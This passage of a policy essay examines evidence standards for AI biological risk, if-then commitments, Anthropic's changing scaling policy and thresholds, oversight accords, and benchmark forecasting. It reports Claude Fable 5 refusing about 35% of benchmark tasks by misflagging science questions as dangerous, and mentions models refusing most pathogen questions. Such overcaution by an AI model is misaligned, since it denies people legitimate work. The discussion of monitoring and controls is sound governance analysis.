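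Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to publish, some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. Nine successful launches before the *Challenger* disaster helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

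Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed industry ties. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

The more useful part of the reply is Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Process rules might require a company to register its models, let outsiders assess them and report incidents. Casper and colleagues grant that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence.

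A training halt or a ban on release is a substantive rule, so on this account weak evidence does count against a precautionary stop, even though it doesn't excuse doing nothing. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and Bommasani both co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, so they have endorsed the same reading of the biological evidence. Advocates of evidence-based policy have also become more specific, and now want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Neither side has settled how much evidence would justify a stop.

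### What would count as proof

A demand for evidence is fair only if some obtainable evidence could meet it. Peppin and colleagues ask for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and for analysis that follows AI's effect through the whole course of an attack. Nobody could ethically run a single experiment that did all of this, because researchers would have to ask people to make a weapon, and anyone who succeeded would then have one. Such an experiment would also be hard to reconcile with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing biological agents without a peaceful justification.

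Laboratory trials with harmless tasks avoid these problems. In *From Protocol to Pipette*, Turner calls for an experiment that runs from an AI-assisted design to a measured physical result. A determined sceptic could still object that a harmless task is not a weapon. Researchers may also have to withhold details that would help an attacker, even if those details would persuade doubters. Transformer reports that national security agencies restrict some of the relevant information, and that Anthropic has said this limits its own understanding of the threat.

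Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a leading sceptic, wants analysts to ask how much a new tool helps a particular user in a particular setting, and she agreed with her interviewer that even 10% would be a lot. Trials of a practical size can reveal a large uplift, but they can't be expected to reveal one that small. Suppose AI raised novices' success rate on a harmless task by a tenth, from 40% to 44%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total.

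Accepting only a complete attack as proof of danger means, in practice, waiting for the attack. Evidence could change someone's mind without an attack if they would accept large, repeated gains on harmless laboratory tasks. Peppin and colleagues seem closer to this second position, since they call for better experiments and for continued assessment of each new generation of models.

### Small or unmeasured

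Some opponents of a stop believe that the risk is small. Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have argued this from the record of past programmes, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think current measures are enough. The claim that the risk is small needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. Much of its support predates modern AI, since Hymans wrote in 2016 and the Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s.

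Other critics of the current evidence, including Epoch AI, Batalis and Turner, say only that nobody has measured the risk well. That doesn't imply that waiting is right, because if the tests can't establish danger, they can't establish safety either, and the risk may turn out to be negligible or enormous.

Turner himself doesn't treat the gap as a reason to wait. In his newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, he wrote that missing a real biological danger does vastly more harm than raising a false alarm, and that critics rarely consider the harm of waiting for certainty.

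## The case for triggers agreed in advance, and how they have been used

Supporters and opponents of an early stop both have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify one. If they decide after the results arrive, their interests can shape the answer. A company with a finished model to sell has a reason to find the results inconclusive, and a campaigner who already opposes the model has a reason to find them alarming. The middle view is that developers and governments should agree beforehand which findings would trigger a response and what that response would be.

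### If-then commitments

The best-known version of this idea is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky works through in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

A developer that makes an if-then commitment agrees to delay release or further development if a model has capability X and protections Y are not yet in place. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He calls this capability a tripwire. Y means that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be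 able to steal the model's files.

The commitment affects training as well as release. A developer without these protections would not be allowed even to store a model trained past the tripwire, so it would have to pause training once its tests suggested that the tripwire was close.

People can accept such a rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year will expect the rule to force real protections soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive can regard it as a promise to run some tests. The rule also helps a company plan, because if it expects to reach the tripwire in two years, it knows roughly when its filters and security must be ready.

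Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. Besides laboratory trials and written questions, Karnofsky suggests an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises novices by text. This doesn't require a capable model, and it tests whether expert advice would help novices. If such advice didn't help, that would cast doubt on the main theory behind the worry about chatbots.

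Written questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire. But testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the developer acts when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

### Panjabi's three signals

Public health officials already use triggers. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes learning one night in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

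Panjabi told him to wait. His team had agreed in advance to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases. The trigger kept them from overreacting, and it would have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three signals, each paired with an action.

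| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone tries to turn a dangerous AI-generated design into physical material | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace their output |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and automated laboratory services expand their screening |

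All three signals concern what people can do with a model's help, so they are much closer to real harm than a benchmark score is. But none of the actions is a stop, and some must be in place before anyone can detect the signals meant to trigger them. Without independent tests, evaluators would probably miss the first signal, and without tracing tools, a supplier may not know that an AI system produced a design it received. Governments would have to adopt the tests and tracing tools now, so the list is partly a plan for monitoring.

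The bird-flu trigger was also easier to check than an AI trigger would be, because hospitals were already counting patients and officials could quickly check for an unusual rise. Nobody routinely measures how much novices can do with the latest model, and a laboratory trial takes months.

Panjabi writes that nothing followed when AI crossed the line Gates described, because nobody had decided what should follow. His claim is stronger for governments, but it overlooks AI companies' own thresholds, which had already led to new safeguards.

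### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A trigger also needs a default for unclear results. Under a rule-out design, the developer must apply protections unless it can show that the model is not dangerous, whereas a rule-in design requires them only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous.

The two designs can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. They give it a written test that 99% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones. Failing the test would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%, while passing would raise it to only 29%. A company that acts unless the chance is below 5% would add protections after a pass. A company that waits for 90% certainty would not, because no result on this test could raise the chance that high.

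As models improve, even harmless ones start to pass the test. If 95% of harmless models passed, a pass would mean about a 21% chance of danger, almost the same as before the test. The company's decision would then depend almost entirely on its default.

The choice of default should depend on what the trigger sets off. If it turns on filters, a false alarm does little harm. If it halts training, either default can fail. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never rule out a tripwire ability completely, so a halt that lasts until they do might never end. If the halt instead requires showing that the model has the ability, it might never begin if that depends on a test nobody can ethically run.

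### The first triggers, in 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025.

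The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk of people with modest resources obtaining chemical or biological weapons. It combined stronger security against theft with classifiers, which are programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of harmful material.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but the model's test results had improved to the point where Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic science background to develop biological weapons. This was a rule-out trigger, and it led to safeguards but did not stop the release.

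In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This decision also led to safeguards, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

These are the best examples in favour of the middle view. Both companies acted while still uncertain about the danger, before any known attack, and a written commitment had given Anthropic time to prepare. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. These examples are much weaker evidence that a company would stop if a trigger required it to, because safeguards were ready and neither company had to give up its product to keep its commitment.

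### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause on its own if protections were not ready. The company judged that the old policy had succeeded in some ways, because it had pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

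Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", and gave biology as its example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk itself, it had little with which to persuade others.

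It also blamed politics. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had promised to have protections ready for its most dangerous future models, but it had left the requirements for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It wrote that it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

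The ambiguity of the evidence explains why Anthropic could not persuade others, but not why it had to give up its own promise. A rule-out trigger is designed for ambiguous evidence, and it had worked with such evidence in 2025. The argument about impossible protections is better, because if no single company can meet the standard, a company that keeps its promise must stop indefinitely while less careful rivals carry on.

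Karnofsky had foreseen this problem in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would let a developer suspend its commitments if a rival that did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause weakens the commitments, but everyone knows the exception in advance.

Version 3.0 made a broader change. It redefined what Anthropic had promised, without imposing a stop or adding a safeguard. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It must also publish a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In the terms Casper and colleagues use for regulation, the company gave up a substantive rule and added process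 rules.

### CB-1 and CB-2 in practice

Anthropic lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, and the one that changed the definition of CB-2 took effect on 26 May. Two weeks later, the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It judged that the model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections against both known and novel weapons.

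A threshold is meant to bind the company before it sees the results. If the company can rewrite the threshold on its own two weeks before it announces a verdict, outsiders have to take the verdict largely on trust. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition to suit the model. Definitions written before anyone has much experience will need correction, and the new one may well be better.

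Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. None of these judgements led to a stop. Fable 5 was briefly withdrawn in June, but that followed a government directive on export controls. CB-1 led to safeguards, while CB-2 led to a new definition and to safeguards that Anthropic added even though it believed no model had crossed that threshold.

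Anthropic did stop some work in November, but for other reasons. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was mainly to secure the model's files and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

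No incident prompted the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay followed the form of an if-then rule, since training would wait until the company met that standard. But Anthropic had set the condition only shortly before, so the delay is better evidence that it is willing to pause than that it is willing to be bound by a condition agreed in advance.

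### Governments and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for biological risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider also assesses it, and a committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

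The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". If companies follow it, monitoring will improve, which could help them notice a dangerous ability and make sure that their directors hear about it. But as Panjabi objects, the companies still decide for themselves when a risk is serious enough to act on. The accord therefore has no trigger, and it has led to no stop.

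Some binding laws cover biological risk. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 includes expert-level help with biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's own trigger can have some legal force. But the company chooses the trigger and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 doesn't set a level of biological ability at which every developer must stop.

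Amodei now wants the law to go further. He proposes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would be an if-then commitment enforced by the state. Because it would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, it would solve part of the problem that led Anthropic to give up its promise.

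In 2024, Karnofsky thought governments might be able to base regulations on well-tested if-then commitments in about two years. The laws on published frameworks partly fulfil that forecast. But he expected companies to work out which commitments were practical before regulators copied them, and Anthropic has since reported that its thresholds are hard to apply. A legislature that wrote one of those thresholds into law today would have to decide how to treat a model when it is unclear whether the model has crossed it.

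### Thresholds that nobody can show to be crossed

CB-2 describes the end of a long process, the development of a novel weapon. Evaluators need evidence that a model can supply what is missing at every stage to conclude that it has crossed this threshold, but a single absent or uncertain ability is enough for them to conclude that it has not. Because nobody can ethically test the whole process, they will nearly always be able to find such a gap.

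In a hypothetical example, a threshold requires five separate abilities, and evaluators are 80% sure that a model has each one. If the five judgements are independent, the chance it has all of them is only 33%. The evaluators can honestly report that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though they think it probably has each ability. A one-in-three chance of having crossed CB-2 would still be alarming.

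A defender of end-point thresholds can argue that if a weapon needs five things and one is missing, there is no weapon, so a model with four of them is less dangerous than a model with five. But evaluators make a mistake when they assume that a model lacks an ability because they have not demonstrated it. A rule-out version of CB-2 would avoid this mistake by requiring the company to act on the 33%.

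Another proposed remedy, from June 2026, is for companies to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add intermediate warning levels based on results they can collect, such as how much time a model saves people in a trial or how often a human has to correct it. Companies would decide in advance how large a change triggers each level and what extra protection that level requires. Partial evidence would then count as a reason to act, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

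Intermediate warning levels would make current practice easier to follow, since Anthropic already adds protections before it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. They would also produce more false alarms. A model that saves a trained team a few days may not help anyone build a weapon, and every extra restriction also affects legitimate biologists. Choosing the levels would take judgement, and an attacker could learn from a very detailed public list which abilities matter most. For these reasons, intermediate levels suit modest measures such as extra testing, stricter user checks or a delay to wider access. Halting training would need stronger grounds than a model reaching a single warning level.

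### What score would have counted?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the system cards in which developers describe their tests, has a more basic complaint. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, finds that the new model is moderately better than the last, and then decides whether that is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold."

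Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, in part because none of the reports that expert teams wrote with its help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he objects to the method. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a score of 5 would trigger CB-2, readers could have checked the result. Without such a number, each model can look like a small step from the one before, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

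Preset numbers can work together with judgement. A company could announce the score at which it will call in outside reviewers and publish its reasons, and leave the final verdict to people. The usual objection to preset numbers is that no single score corresponds to danger. Testers may choose a bad number, a team may do well because of its own skill, and a company under pressure may prefer a test that its model is likely to fail. But if the score only triggers a review, a badly chosen number would cause some delay and embarrassment, and a company whose model exceeded it could not stay silent.

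Some triggers avoid the measurement problem because they depend on events that are easy to observe. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait is meant to slow AI's role in its own development and is unrelated to biology, but the same design could work there. For example, a developer could promise not to publish a model's weights until outside testers have spent a set period testing its biological capabilities, regardless of how it scores.

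### Can a company bind itself to stop?

Anthropic's abandoned commitments to pause became an issue again in November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, when the Center for AI Safety led a statement against it. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) mainly charges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to abandon unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026). Within a week, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

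The statement is mainly about loss of control, so it adds no evidence on biology, but its point about the pause applies to biology too. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the promise to be hard to keep. Investors, rivals and governments now have less reason to rely on any threshold the company announces.

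Anthropic can reply that it was honest about the change, explained it at length and made it before any crisis. It can argue that keeping an impossible promise on paper and breaking it later would do more damage to trust. It can also point to the six-week training delay, announced less than two weeks after the statement. Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic could have skipped the delay without breaking any rule.

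*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the criticism further. It describes commitments that people might have made in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that companies should honour them now because models have done or nearly done these things. Nobody made those commitments, and with hindsight it is easy to write one whose condition has already been met. But the post identifies a real danger, which is that people get used to each new ability and raise the threshold for acting. The biological record is a little more reassuring, because Anthropic wrote down a biological commitment in 2023 and put the required safeguards in place when the time came in 2025.

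Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks even Amodei's proposed laws would fall short. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. His argument concerns the control of superintelligent AI, and a biological filter does not need a decade of research. But a national trigger for biology would also fall short, because it cannot prevent a developer in another country from publishing an equally capable open-weight model.

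Karnofsky, who did as much as anyone to promote voluntary commitments, wrote in 2024 that they were useful for early experiments but that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought developers would eventually need stricter rules than they would write for themselves, and probably international coordination.

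## Whether benchmarks and scaling laws allow a forecast

Triggers work best if developers can forecast when models will reach them and prepare in time. Developers might be able to base such forecasts on scaling laws or on the past rise in benchmark scores.

### What a scaling law predicts

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

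The classical scaling laws come from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains, they relate loss to model size, data and computing power under controlled conditions. For computing power, the relationship has roughly this form:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant A sets the height of the curve, and α determines how fast the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as C grows.

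Suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.15 and a model has a loss of 2.2, so the avoidable part of the loss is 0.5. Ten times the computing power multiplies that part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which reduces it to about 0.35 and the total loss to about 2.05. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 11% to about 13%.

The law predicts only this average error on text, not whether the better model can solve a virology problem, let alone whether anyone could do harm with the answer. A large change in a narrow field can also barely affect the average. If one token in 10,000 concerned virology, a model could cut its loss on those tokens by one unit, nearly tripling the probability it gives to the right token, and the overall average would fall by only 0.0001.

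### From loss to a task score

To forecast a benchmark score, researchers also need to relate loss to the share of questions a model gets right. They often first predict a stand-in for ability, such as the loss or the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and then fit a curve from the stand-in to the score.

The second link is much less reliable than the first. Models that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size or training data, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls this relationship "far from absolute" and finds little consensus on how to make such forecasts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of 66 tasks, some scores rose steadily with scale, others levelled off and a few got worse. Predictions from the usual S-shaped curve were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points, and a neural network that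 learned to extrapolate from earlier scores reduced the error to 1.99 points. That may be accurate enough for planning a training run, but a biosecurity forecast depends on only a few tasks, and an average over 66 can conceal a large error on any one of them.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the computing power used in pretraining. Simple curves often fit well when one team trains a family of models in the same way.

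Frontier models are not such a family, because each company uses its own data and methods and then puts the model through post-training, a later stage in which it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling* points out that post-training can change scores substantially without any change in the computing power used in pretraining. Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024 to deal with these differences. The laws are curves fitted to the results of many existing models from different developers. They cover the models that people use, but they can't separate the effect of computing power from the effects of everything else that changed between models.

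### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities arrived like that, a trend line fitted to smaller models would not predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an arithmetic answer has 20 digits, and a model gets credit only if all 20 are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will score about 1%. At 90% per digit it scores 12%, at 95% it scores 36%, and at 99% it scores 82%. As the model steadily improves at single digits, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When the researchers switched to rules that gave partial credit,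 many of the reported jumps became smooth curves.

This helps forecasters, who can use the smooth measure to work out when the strict one will rise sharply, but it is less reassuring about danger. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a project, the strict score is the one that matters to the person attempting it, and the jump is real for them whatever its cause. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the project has, whether mistakes tend to occur together, and how many a person would catch. Researchers can easily measure these things for arithmetic, but they cannot ethically do so for a weapon.

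In a later paper, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and Miranda tried to predict how often a model would solve problems that require a written solution, such as mathematics, using only the results of models trained with less computing power. They compared forecasts based on computing power, on model size and amount of data, and on the probability that a model gives to a known correct solution. All three did about equally well. So researchers can sometimes forecast performance even on complex tasks, if they have a smooth trend and a way to check the answers.

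### The virology record

The most cited biology trend comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. They concern methods that could serve both research and misuse, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

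These percentages can exaggerate differences in knowledge, because the VCT also has an all-or-nothing rule. A question can have several correct answers, and a model must select all of them and nothing else. If every question listed five statements and each was judged independently, the experts' score of 22% would mean judging about 74% of the statements correctly. A score of 44% would mean about 85%, and a score of 61%, nearly three times the experts' score, would mean about 91%.

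In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. Over that period the best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests. Scores on some of the older tests had levelled off well below 100%, which Justen thought might reflect errors in the answer keys.

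Scores have risen further since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

| Who or what took the VCT | Date of result | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | April 2025 | 22.1% | Götting and colleagues |
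| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Götting and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 55% (59% on the older version) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 59% (56% on the older version) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | SecureBio |

The long-term rise is far too large to be noise, but small differences between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated its VCT testing software for newer models, Opus 5's score fell four points and Mythos 5's rose three, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful.

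Among SecureBio's other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than earlier models on one about human pathogens, but worse on one about general molecular biology methods and another about very rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in the model's biological capabilities. A forecaster who looked only at the specialist test might conclude that progress had stopped, even though the VCT results suggested that it was continuing.

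### Combining the tests into an index

One way to handle conflicting tests is to combine them. SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio calculates with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

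score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (M − D))).

M is the model's capability, and D and s are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when M equals D. A computer estimates all three together from a large table of results, so a model can have an index value without results from every benchmark.

The slope describes how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on the one with a slope of 0.21. A steep test distinguishes well between models near its difficulty level but is almost useless for comparing models far above or far below it, because those all score close to 100% or 0%.

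"Slope" also means the rate at which the index rises over time, which is the figure a forecaster wants. The unit is somewhat arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Nobody has established that the next 20 points would add as much useful ability, or as much danger, as the 20 between those two models.

An index is useful for forecasting because it can continue after an old benchmark stops being useful, as long as newer and harder ones overlap with it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the approach, uses it to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. But the method places every model on a single line from less to more capable. If a model improves at virology and gets worse at molecular biology, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its index value depends on which tests the index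 includes and how sharply scores on each one rise with capability.

The biology index covers a narrower subject than Epoch AI's general index, but the two may well rise together. SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that trends in biology seemed to be lining up with those in other fields. If so, the general index, which draws on many more kinds of test, could help predict the biology index over several years.

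The Epoch index is a poor guide to the difference between two similar models. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's own version of the index gave Opus 5 162.1 and Fable 5 161. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, scored four points higher than Opus 5 on the updated VCT and three points lower on the older version.

### How refusals distort the scores

Newer models often refuse to answer biology questions, and testers have to decide how to score the refusals. If a model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and gets 39 of the other 65 right, it scores 39% when refusals count as wrong answers and 60% when testers leave them out. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get, but the higher one is closer to what the model can do, which matters more if somebody steals the model or its safeguards fail.

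SecureBio's 61% score for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes questions the model refused. Excluding them works well if a model refuses few questions, or if those it refuses are about as hard as the rest, but can fail badly otherwise. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both appeared to do better than GPT-5.5. But Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%, while GPT-5.5 answered almost all of them. The two older models may have known more, or they may have answered easier questions.

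Sometimes a second model completes part of a benchmark. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a general test of long tasks. Fable 5 flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators had to report results that included Opus 4.8's work separately from results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone.

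Anthropic avoids part of the problem by running some biology tests on an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. A trend line may therefore include both a released model and an unreleased version of another. If refusals count as wrong answers, the line may also flatten as safeguards improve, even though the models' abilities are still growing.

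### Why past progress may mislead

Saturation is the most familiar problem. Cai said in December 2025 that many biology tests were already "pretty much saturated". VCT scores can still rise above 61%, but the percentage of experts beaten reached its maximum in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. By Cai's account, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already matched the median expert. Nearly every frontier model passes Anthropic's mark, so it doesn't help predict the next threshold.

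A plateau in benchmark scores can also mislead. If a tenth of a test's official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score only around 90%, and a forecaster may wrongly conclude that AI has reached its limit.

Training data can distort the trend in either direction. Models may have been trained on a benchmark's questions, or on very similar tasks, before they are tested. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that such training can make progress look more predictable than it is. It also confuses comparisons over time, because newer models may have had more of it. Companies can lower biology scores by removing dangerous material before training. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio has given developers lists of topics to remove, and that developers used them for several frontier models. The trend then partly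 reflects safety policy, which may change.

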